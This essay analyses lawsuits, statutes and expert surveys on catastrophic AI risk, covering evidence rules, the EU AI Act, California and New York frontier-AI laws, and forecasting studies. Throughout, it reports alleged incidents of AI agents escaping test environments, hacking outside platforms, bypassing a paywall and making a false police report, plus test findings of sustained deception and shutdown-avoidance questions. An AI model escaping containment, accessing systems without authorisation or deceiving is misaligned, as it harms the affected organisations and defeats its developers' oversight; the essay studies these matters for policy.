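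The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* opens by alleging that in July 2026, hundreds of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from protected environments at OpenAI and hacked another company's online platform. It alleges that OpenAI did not notice for days. The complaint also cites press reports that OpenAI's agents tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library and breached an Australian government health database, and that Anthropic's models made a false report to the Philadelphia police and bypassed a paywall around Georgia's vote-count data.

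These incidents strengthen the suit because part of it now concerns events that have already happened. If the allegations are true, the companies' agents sometimes do things nobody authorised, and the companies may learn of it late. But a bypassed paywall is weak evidence of how likely an AI system is to help someone make a biological weapon. The plaintiffs also need evidence against each of the five companies, and a breach by an OpenAI agent does not show that Google has lost control of its AI systems.

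### Why the executives' words can count as evidence

The complaint relies heavily on statements by the companies' leaders as evidence of the danger of catastrophe. It quotes Altman's 2015 remark that AI "will probably most likely lead to the end of the world". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25 percent, and Musk spoke of "civilization destruction". The complaint also cites a Google DeepMind paper that discusses harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". The most recent statement is from Anthropic's 10 November filing with securities regulators, which, according to the complaint, warns that a catastrophic AI incident might do more harm than the entire insurance industry could underwrite.

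Russell could not repeat such estimates to a jury, but these plaintiffs may be able to use some of them directly. Hearsay rules exist mainly because the other side cannot question a person who is not in court. A defendant can send its own witnesses to explain its words, so both federal and California law let a plaintiff use a defendant's statements against that defendant. The speaker generally need not be an expert or show how he reached his conclusion.

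The rule has limits that affect several of the quotations. Plaintiffs can use a statement only against the party that made it, so Amodei's 25 percent figure is evidence against Anthropic but not against Meta. In California, an employee's statement counts as the company's only if the employee had authority to speak for it on the subject. Amodei clearly has that authority. Altman's 2015 remarks are harder to use because he is not a defendant himself, and one of them comes from a blog post he wrote that February, about ten months before OpenAI launched. Musk compared AI to "summoning the demon" in 2014, nine years before he started xAI, which later merged with SpaceX.

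A judge who admits Amodei's estimate must still decide what it proves. His phrase could cover many outcomes short of extinction. It does not show how much of the danger comes from Anthropic, or how much would remain if the five defendants stopped and other companies continued. He gave no calculation that another expert could check. The securities filing has a different weakness: companies can be sued for omitting a serious risk, so their lawyers tend to list remote ones too.

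The statements are much better evidence of what the companies knew, which can matter in a nuisance case. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld a nuisance finding against former makers of lead paint because they had promoted it for homes while knowing it was hazardous. Amodei would have difficulty claiming that nobody had warned him about AI. But lead paint had already harmed children, and the AI plaintiffs would still have to prove that the danger the defendants described is real.

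If the 25 percent figure were accurate, the error-cost formula would favour intervention whenever failing to act was more than three times as bad as acting needlessly. A catastrophe would easily meet that condition. California judges would instead ask whether the plaintiffs have shown, under the ordinary civil standard of proof, that a practice is unlawful and likely to continue.

### Standing, expert testimony and the terms of an order

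Private plaintiffs can sue under the Unfair Competition Law only if they lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reports that the nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other planned work to respond to the threats from advancing AI models. In 2023 the California Supreme Court accepted this kind of loss in a doctors' association's suit against the insurer Aetna. An organisation can sue if it spent money or staff time countering a practice that threatened its existing mission, but the costs of the lawsuit do not count.

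The nonprofits can therefore claim an injury they have already suffered, whereas Wagner, the collider plaintiff, could claim only one he feared. The nonprofits would probably do worse in federal court, because in 2024 the US Supreme Court held that a group cannot obtain standing merely by spending money to oppose a policy. Even in California, the companies can ask which of the five practices caused which expense, since a group that paid staff to respond to a hacking incident has not necessarily lost anything because of superintelligence.

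The plaintiffs' experts would have to satisfy *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California*, a 2012 decision that requires California judges to screen expert testimony, much as *Daubert* requires federal judges to do. Sargon, a small dental implant company that had earned $101,000 in 1998, claimed that the university had breached a contract to test its implant and that the breach had cost the company between $200 million and more than $1 billion. Its expert assumed that Sargon could have become a world leader and based his figures on the profits of existing world leaders. The trial judge excluded his testimony. The California Supreme Court agreed, holding that judges must reject expert opinions that are speculative, rely on unsuitable material or do not follow from the material they rely on.

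*Sargon* is a difficult precedent for experts on AI catastrophe, because the excluded witness had also predicted something unprecedented by analogy with dissimilar cases. An expert who reasons from human intelligence or nuclear weapons to future AI would have to explain why the comparison holds. Testimony from a security specialist who has examined how agents escaped from a test environment would be much easier to admit. Under *Sargon*, as under *Daubert*, disagreement among AI researchers would not in itself justify excluding one side.

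Screening experts would matter less in this suit than in the Bendectin or acetaminophen cases. Plaintiffs have no right to a jury under California's Unfair Competition Law, so the judge who screens the experts would also decide whether to believe them. She could admit a doubtful forecast and then give it little weight. She might also be more willing than Gonzalez Rogers was to hear about extinction, since the danger is central to this suit and judges worry less about prejudicing themselves than about prejudicing a jury.

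Drafting an order may be the hardest part. A judge can punish a company for disobeying an injunction, so the injunction must make clear what it forbids. A ban on developing new models would have to say whether fixing a security flaw in an existing one counts as development. Counting fixes as development would prevent some safety work, but exempting them might lead companies to describe ordinary improvements as fixes. The order would also leave AI companies that are not defendants free to continue.

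Other plaintiffs have asked for less. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 over harm to children, and *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September the state asked for a temporary order against building new models without independent guardrails. Eight states sued OpenAI in October and want it to stop developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values. Florida's request is the most workable, because a judge can check whether an outside body has reviewed a model. "Aligned with human values" is so vague that a judge and OpenAI could disagree in good faith about whether the company had complied.

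A judge might also conclude that the question belongs to legislators. California courts can decline an unfair-competition claim that would require them to set complex economic policy, and ordering the five companies to stop developing AI would arguably require that. The plaintiffs can answer that a judge needs no new policy to enforce existing laws against hacking. That answer supports an order against releasing agents that break into computers, but not one against all further development.

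Bot Mutiny found that, as of 13 November, no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled. Meta declined to comment, and the other companies did not immediately reply to reporters. Florida's motion was also pending. After Florida filed it, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models and would not resume without additional safeguards. The pause suggests that a company can stop for a time, but it also lets OpenAI argue that a court order is unnecessary. Another lawsuit accuses Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. A court order to stop would at least remove the need for such an agreement.

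### How judges treated experts on social media

The nearest comparison courts have tested is the litigation over whether social media platforms addict and harm young users. Researchers disagree about how much of heavy users' mental illness the platforms cause, since unhappy teenagers may also spend more time online. Thousands of families, along with school districts and states, have sued companies including Meta, YouTube, TikTok and Snap. The school districts allege public nuisance, as the AI plaintiffs do.

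In the state cases, Judge Carolyn Kuhl of Los Angeles applied *Sargon* to the plaintiffs' experts in September 2025. The companies had asked her to exclude all 11 who proposed to testify on general causation (Los Angeles Superior Court, *Social Media Cases*, 2025). According to Bronstad's *Judge Permits 10 Plaintiffs’ Experts to Testify in Social Media Addiction Cases* (2025), she admitted 10 and found their methods reliable. Kuhl ruled only on admissibility, so the plaintiffs' lead lawyer goes too far in Law360's *Social Media Giants Must Face Expert Testimony On Harm* (2025) by saying the ruling "affirms the strength of the scientific evidence".

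Kuhl also had to consider Section 230, a federal law that protects online platforms from liability for what their users post. *Social Media Giants Lose Challenge to Experts Testifying on Harm*, by Mekelburg, quotes her saying that many of the experts made "the unsurprising observation" that some of what users post can harm minors. She let them testify because the plaintiffs were suing over the platforms' design and operation. The Los Angeles Superior Court's *Minute Order* (2025) shows that Meta argued again before the first trial that content was the real source of the injuries, but Kuhl let the case proceed.

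Gonzalez Rogers handles the federal social media addiction cases. On 30 March 2026, five days after her order on Russell, she excluded three opinions by two of the companies' experts. Daily Journal's *Defense experts barred in federal social media addiction trial* (2026) reports that, at a trial planned for June, the companies therefore could not present expert testimony that social media isn't harmful for children. The same standard applies to defendants' experts, although most disputes over gatekeeping concern plaintiffs' experts.

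Defence lawyers think the federal court was too lenient towards the plaintiffs. Hollingsworth LLP's *The Social Media MDL Shows Why Rule 702 Must Be Properly Enforced* (2026) argues that some judges still let jurors decide whether expert testimony is reliable, despite the 2023 amendment. In July, Gonzalez Rogers also refused to exclude a damages expert hired by 29 states, according to Law360's docket. By early September, Meta had agreed to a $17.1 billion settlement with 29 states. As in the breast implant litigation, the settlement leaves the scientific question open.

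These rulings should encourage the AI plaintiffs in one respect, because experts on one side of an unresolved scientific debate could testify. But the social media experts could study millions of users and real illnesses. AI experts can do something similar for hacking and harm to chatbot users, but not for human extinction. A judge could reasonably admit their testimony on hacking and harm to users and exclude it on extinction, which is roughly how Gonzalez Rogers treated Russell.

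### Who holds the evidence

Even a good expert for the plaintiff needs information to analyse, and most of it belongs to the AI companies. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) examines lawsuits over AI and older automated systems and identifies seven things that developers usually have and their opponents lack: the models, training data, internal documentation, usage logs, expertise, computing power, and the technical infrastructure to run tests.

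Cen and colleagues describe a "Catch-22" in which plaintiffs must justify a request for access with facts they can learn only by getting access. A company can object that the request is too vague, that its published descriptions are enough, or that the material is a trade secret. Because the plaintiff has the burden of proof, the company can win by keeping evidence private, even if it would have helped the plaintiff. They call this the "privatization of proof".

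Their clearest example is TrueAllele, a program that calculates how strongly a mixed DNA sample points to a suspect. Defendants in criminal cases have asked to see its source code, the instructions its programmers wrote. Courts refused to compel disclosure in 21 of the 24 proceedings where this was in dispute. A California court said in 2015 that published articles and patents described the method well enough. In 2021 a New Jersey court ordered disclosure, partly because TrueAllele's developer had written six of the seven peer-reviewed studies that supported the program.

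The New Jersey defendant had an advantage that most plaintiffs lack, because a judge in an earlier case had ordered the release of the code for a similar program. Experts who examined that code found that the program discarded some of the weaker DNA data. Nobody could have discovered this from the published method, and it was later shown to overstate the likelihood of guilt. The finding doesn't prove that TrueAllele has the same flaw, but it shows that a description of the method is not always enough. AI models are even harder to judge from a description, because two models trained by nearly identical procedures can behave differently.

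Cen and colleagues propose a three-part test for judges, based on how relevant the evidence is, how necessary it is, and whether the burden of producing it is proportionate. They also argue that one form of access can often replace another. A company that refuses to hand over a model could instead let the plaintiff's experts run enough tests on it and read the relevant logs. This would work well for the alleged hacking, where the main questions are what the agents did and when the company found out. Because the companies regularly update and retire models, a judge would need to issue an early order to preserve the evidence.

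The nonprofits need less of this help than most plaintiffs to begin their case, because the press has reported many of the incidents and executives have described the dangers in public. They would need it to show how often such incidents happen, what the companies' own tests found, and whether safeguards are improving. Even complete access might not be enough to establish the chance of a catastrophe. The nonprofits say in their complaint that the companies do not fully understand their own systems, so the proof they need may not exist in anyone's files.

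## What AI laws require developers and regulators to show

The nonprofits suing the AI companies in San Francisco must rely on evidence that the companies mostly hold. A legislature can instead order developers to test their models and report what they find. The European Union did this in 2024, and California and New York followed in 2025. None of the three requires developers to get a regulator's approval before release, though the EU requires this for pesticides and food additives. A developer can therefore release a model while experts still disagree about its risks, and the law has to specify who must prove what after the release.

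### The EU's presumption of systemic risk

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". *Article 55*, an annotated text of those duties on artificialintelligenceact.eu, includes the definition of the term. A systemic risk comes from a model's most advanced capabilities, can spread at scale, and has a significant impact on the EU market. That impact can come from the model's reach or from foreseeable harm to such things as public health, safety and fundamental rights. The definition doesn't specify a number of deaths or a sum of money.

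Officials would struggle to apply those words to a new model, so the Act adds a numerical threshold. *Article 51*, in the European Commission's official online edition of the Act, presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). A common way to estimate this number is to multiply the model's parameters (its adjustable internal values) by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in its training data, and then by six. By this estimate, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. Training the same model on 20 trillion tokens would take 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is slightly above it.

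A developer whose model crosses the threshold has two weeks to notify the Commission. Under Article 52 of the EU AI Act, the developer may argue that the model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The Commission must reject the argument if the developer can't demonstrate this. Unresolved disagreement among experts therefore counts against the developer, whereas in the Benzene case it counted against the agency.

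The burden is different for smaller models. The Commission may designate one as having systemic risk but must apply criteria such as training data size and number of users, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

A presumption based on computing power is reasonable here, even though computing power is a crude measure of danger, because the consequences of a mistake are fairly minor. A developer wrongly covered by the rule keeps its product but must test the model with state-of-the-art methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft.

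The Act does not specify how far a developer must reduce the risks. Much of the detail is in a voluntary code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025. Developers that sign it must decide in advance what level of risk they will accept from weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and justify that level to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement arm. They must normally also let independent evaluators test the model. A developer that doesn't sign must show that it complies by other adequate means. In both cases, the developer is the first to judge whether its model is safe enough.

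### Sixty experts and their alerts

The AI Office can consult a scientific panel of 60 experts, whom the European Commission appointed in June 2026. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) bars members from working for an AI provider during their two-year term, or having a contract with one that could affect their independence. It does not exclude people for past jobs or stated opinions. The Commission's list of members includes Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton, who both used to work at OpenAI, and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who has long warned that people could lose control of AI.

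The selectors for the breast implant panel would have rejected Bengio because he had taken a position. The EU's approach seems better for this subject, because a panel of people with no view on AI risk would probably include few who understand the most advanced models. But companies that lose a dispute can point to panel members' past statements.

Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has "reason to suspect" that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. This is a much lower standard than "more likely than not". However, at least 31 of the 60 members, a simple majority, must agree. If 30 members thought a model dangerous and 30 disagreed, the panel could not issue an alert.

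The expert leading one of the panel's tasks can ask the AI Office to obtain documents from a developer if a third of the members, or 20 people, support the request. It makes sense to require fewer votes for a request than for a warning, since the documents may settle the disagreement.

The AI Office has two weeks to deal with a complete alert, and may close it without acting. The regulation requires the office to give reasons when it refuses a request for documents, but not when it closes an alert. No court has decided whether the duty in *Pfizer* to give scientific reasons for rejecting a committee's opinion also applies to closed alerts. If it did, the panel would have much more influence.

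### Enforcement since August 2026

The EU's duties for these models took effect in August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A Commission spokesman said in September that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The office's evaluation unit had only 36 staff when these powers began (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

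The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI developers (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The office then took up the summer's hacking incidents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that the Commission is investigating OpenAI, whose agent broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and Anthropic, whose model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient.

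The scientific panel contributed questions to the requests. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that the two companies had to list every case in which a model broke containment, state whether the EU was affected, and describe what they changed as a result.

Lawyers dispute whether the Act applies to these incidents. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, and the agents escaped during testing. The Commission can answer that Article 55 requires developers to assess risks from "the development" of a model, which would mean little if everything before release were exempt. The companies can reply that this covers only the development of models that later go on the market. If the companies are right, a developer could keep its most dangerous model for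 internal use, and the Act would not require a risk assessment for it.

The AI Office also depends on developers for most of its information. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face hack from a company's blog post. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which campaign groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell argue that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results for itself. The lack of independent checks undermines the presumption, because a developer that understates its computing power might never have to rebut it.

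### SB 1047 and the governor's veto

California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in August 2024. It covered models whose training cost over $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure. The bill required developers to be able to shut a model down, to hire an outside auditor every year, and to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm". It also prohibited them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling such harm.

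The bill's examples of critical harm included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They also included the same level of casualties or damage from a model that acted with limited human oversight and did something that would be a crime if a person did it.

"Reasonable care" is the ordinary test for negligence, so the state's attorney general would have had to prove in court that a developer had been careless. Under Judge Learned Hand's classic 1947 test, which works much like the error-cost formula, a developer must take a precaution if it costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the loss. The developer would have to pay for a $10 million safeguard against a $50 billion disaster if the chance of the disaster was 1 in 1,000, but not if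 it was 1 in 10,000. As in the drug and chemical cases, the outcome would depend on which expert the court believed, but there would be no past disasters from which to calculate a rate.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He wanted rules based on an empirical analysis of where the technology was heading, but he agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

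The same month, Newsom asked three prominent academics to lead a study of the subject. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) acknowledged that experts disagree about how likely severe harms are. It recommended policies that would produce more evidence, including public disclosure, incident reporting, outside evaluation and whistleblower protection. It called thresholds such as computing power "often imperfect but necessary".

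### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Newsom signed a successor, SB 53, exactly a year after his veto. It uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so his objection to regulating by size cannot have been decisive. The more important change is that SB 53 requires large developers (those with annual revenue above $500 million) to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, rather than requiring models to be safe.

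New York's RAISE Act was originally closer to SB 1047. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to SB 53.

| Law | Deaths or serious injuries | Damage | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No figure | No figure | Enforceable since August 2026 |
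| SB 1047 | "Mass casualties" | At least $500 million | Vetoed in 2024 |
| SB 53 | More than 50 people | More than $1 billion | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act, as first passed | 100 or more people | At least $1 billion | Amended before taking effect |
| RAISE Act, as amended | More than 50 people | More than $1 billion | Takes effect in January 2027 |

Under SB 53, either figure is enough, but the harm must come from a single incident, so ten separate incidents that killed ten people each would not count. In that incident, a model must also give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade its developer's or user's control.

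These figures define how severe a harm must be, but no law in the table specifies how likely it must be. SB 53 refers only to a "foreseeable and material" risk. Two experts could both read the statute correctly and still disagree about whether a 1 in 1,000 chance of 1,000 deaths is material.

SB 53 also requires developers to publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, including how far outside evaluators were involved. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York will allow 72 hours. A developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it has a defence if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable at the time. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation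 in California, while in New York it is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The two states therefore rarely have to decide which expert is right about a model. They ask whether the developer did what it promised and described the risk honestly, which a court can usually establish from documents. But a developer can comply by publishing a weak plan and following it.

### Federal preemption

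Congress has not displaced these state laws, though two drafts this year would have. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed that large developers address and disclose "catastrophic" risks. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, their draft would also stop states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". That phrase probably covers SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

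In September, Senate negotiators went further with a draft that would override state AI laws but also impose a duty of care on developers and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The talks had stalled by the end of that month (Everett and Gold 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, so the next attempt may look quite different.

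In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so developers must still obey SB 53 unless Congress overrides it or a court blocks it. Whether federal law overrides state rules can depend on the exact wording of a federal clause, as *Durnell* showed for pesticides.

### Proposals that would shift the burden further

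Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, and pause the development of advanced AI. The government would only have to show that a model had a forbidden trait, not that it was likely to hurt anyone, so experts would argue about the definitions instead of the danger. Reason, a libertarian magazine, argued in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026) that the bill would also cover existing systems. In November, Casar said a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI would be a priority in the next Congress.

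The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports a voluntary proposal that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made on 30 November. They want AI developers to agree on limits to how far models may exceed human ability, and to raise each limit only for developers that show adequate safeguards. Unlike SB 53, this would put the burden of proof on the developer, and doubt about its safeguards would keep it at the current limit.

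Such a limit needs a measure of ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the words that actually come next probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, then

**perplexity = 1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)**

A model that gives each correct word a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4. If that probability rises to one half, the perplexity falls to 2, so a lower score means better prediction. The measure is attractive because anyone with the model and an agreed set of texts can calculate it without needing a panel to decide what counts as dangerous.

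Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work together on the idea, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also warned that a limit would push developers toward more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. That training can make a model much better at hacking, for example, without making it better at predicting text. Anthropic would be subject to the limit, but Kaplan's objection is sound, because experts who agreed on a model's perplexity could still disagree about what the model can do.

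### How official bodies record disagreement

Legislators and regulators who want a neutral account of the science can turn to the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs. Its writers describe the range of opinion rather than voting or averaging their estimates, and they make no policy recommendations. The first edition recorded that some experts thought loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and others gave it a modest likelihood but thought it severe enough to deserve attention. The second edition, with contributions from more than 100 experts, was published in February 2026, before that summer's escapes. It said that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control but were improving in relevant areas.

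This format helps answer the question Judge Pointer put to his breast implant panel, whether other qualified scientists could legitimately disagree. It is less helpful for deciding how much weight a view deserves, because "some experts" could mean half the field or one researcher in fifty.

The United Nations has a separate body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members the following February, over the objection of the United States. Its job is to summarise existing research each year without telling governments what to do. Unlike the EU, neither the panel nor the International AI Safety Report can demand a developer's documents.

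Agreement between official bodies is also weaker evidence when the same people sit on them. Bengio chairs the international report and sits on the EU's panel. He reviewed a draft of the California report, as did Brundage and Markus Anderljung, who is also on the EU's panel. The three groups that studied breast implants had less overlap in membership.

### One disputed model under each law

Suppose a developer with $5 billion in annual revenue trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. The developer promises in its published plan to apply strict safeguards if a model at least doubles the share of novices who can complete a test task related to biological weapons. It gives the task to 100 people with the model and 100 without. Fourteen succeed with the model and ten without, a ratio of 1.4, so the developer announces that the model is below its danger threshold.

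An outside expert objects that the testers gave up too early. In her own trial, 6 of 20 people succeed with the model and 2 of 20 without it, a ratio of 3. Her trial is small, and chance alone would produce a gap that large in the same direction about 12 percent of the time. The developer's result is also imprecise, with a margin of error from about 0.65 to 3.0. Neither trial shows which side of the threshold the model is on, so the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof.

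In the EU, the model already falls under the systemic-risk rules because of its computing power, and a ratio of 1.4 would not exempt it. The developer would have to show that its testing was state of the art, and the expert's criticism is directly relevant to that question. She could file a complaint or try to persuade the scientific panel, which would need 20 votes to seek the developer's records and 31 to issue an alert. The AI Office could then run its own test and order safeguards. The developer could sell the model in the meantime unless the office restricted it.

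California's SB 53 would let the developer release the model. The developer would have to publish a summary of its assessment, including the role of outside evaluators. If it followed its plan and honestly and reasonably believed its result, it would have broken no rule, even if the expert later turned out to be right. It would face greater legal risk if it had told the public that its trial ruled out a doubling, because a doubling is within the trial's margin of error. New York's law will work in much the same way from January.

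Under SB 1047, the attorney general could have asked a court to stop the release, but would have had to prove that the risk was unreasonable. The expert's trial alone would probably not have proved that. The House draft would require the developer to address and disclose the risk, while the Senate draft would let federal officials block the model if they found it unsafe. Under the superintelligence ban, the two trials would matter only if the model had one of the forbidden traits.

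OpenAI's proposal would first require comparing the model's perplexity with the agreed limit. If the model was within the limit, the dispute over biological weapons would not matter. A developer that wanted to exceed the limit would have to show that its safeguards were adequate, and a trial that can't rule out a threefold increase would be poor evidence that stronger safeguards are unnecessary.

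## How much evidence AI regulation should require

Legislators who choose among these laws are also choosing how much evidence the government needs before it restricts an AI model. They cannot simply ask experts how dangerous AI is, because estimates of the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or something close to it) differ between groups of experts and forecasters by a factor of more than a hundred.

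### What recent surveys found

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts see one another's anonymous ratings and reasons between rounds and can revise their own. The experts rated 24 risks over the five years to late 2030. Assuming that companies and governments carry on as they are, the experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. They rated dangerous capabilities, such as skill at deception or cyberattacks, highest at 21.5 percent. Even assuming practical safeguards, they put all 24 risks above 5 percent.

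The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a survey from May and June of that year, produced much lower figures. The median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.08 percent if AI progresses slowly and 1 percent if it progresses rapidly. For a catastrophe by 2100, the estimates were 2 percent and 10 percent.

The surveys conflict less than they seem, because their definitions of catastrophe differ. The institute asked about the deaths of more than a tenth of the world's people (about 800 million) within five years. Saeri and colleagues counted one million deaths as a catastrophe, or a financial loss above $100 billion, less than a tenth of one percent of annual world output. They also warn that their figures summarise beliefs, not measured frequencies. The margin of error for dangerous capabilities, 16.9 to 26.4 percent, applies to the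 panel's average opinion and doesn't show how far that opinion might be from the truth.

Experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) agree more about smaller disasters. The institute also asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The median expert put the chance by 2050 at 62 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 70 percent. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophe using a similar number of deaths, but only from certain causes. Many experts therefore think harm on roughly that scale is more likely than not, but give low odds to the much larger disasters that dominate public debate.

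### Why sceptics and the concerned stay apart

In a 2022 forecasting tournament, experts put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent and superforecasters put it at 0.38 percent, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*. To find out why they disagreed, the organisers had 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters, and 11 concerned experts spend eight weeks in 2023 reading, forecasting and arguing with one another, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. The median sceptic's forecast moved from 0.10 to 0.12 percent and the median concerned participant's from 25 to 20 percent, though many said the arguments were not what changed their forecasts.

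Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap. Both agreed that AI would probably surpass people at most economically important mental work by 2100. They disagreed about how soon AI would far exceed human abilities in every field, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the many species that died out after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived.

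The participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would do most to bring the groups together. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that AI systems can copy themselves and avoid being shut down. But the institute expected the answer to narrow the 22.7-percentage-point gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant by only about 1.2 points.

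Past accuracy gives no reason to favour experts over superforecasters, or the reverse. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared the two groups' forecasts on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The groups did equally well overall, and both underestimated AI progress.

Opinions about AI's impact do change, but slowly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers 264 people who rated AI's likely impact by 2040 in mid-2025 and again nine months later, on a ten-level scale where 8 is comparable to electricity. The experts' average rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three quarters of participants stayed within one point of their first rating. All these surveys closed before OpenAI's agents escaped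 in July 2026, so they can't be used to judge whether the escapes changed anyone's mind.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, offers another explanation. The 111 experts surveyed tended to see AI either as a tool that people can control or as an agent that they may be unable to control. The least worried were also the least familiar with research on AI safety. About 63 percent had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals will tend to seek the same means, such as self-preservation. Not knowing the research may make people less worried, but people who already worry also have more reason to read it. Only about a tenth of those invited replied, and most of the safety researchers came from one fellowship programme.

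Field's most useful finding for policy is that 77 percent of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43 percent agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least a fifth must have agreed with both, which is consistent because someone can think the danger is exaggerated and still want people to work on it.

### What is now observed

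Some of what the two groups debated in 2023 has since at least partly happened. The table separates observed behaviour from predictions about where it leads. Its two test results come from *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| AI agents break into outside computer systems without permission | Observed in 2026 |
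| AI models keep up a deception | Observed in tests, 85 percent of the time in one study |
| AI models recommend using tactical nuclear weapons | Observed in 95 percent of one study's simulated crises |
| Leaders in a real crisis would follow such advice | Extrapolation |
| Agents could survive a determined worldwide effort to shut them down | Extrapolation |
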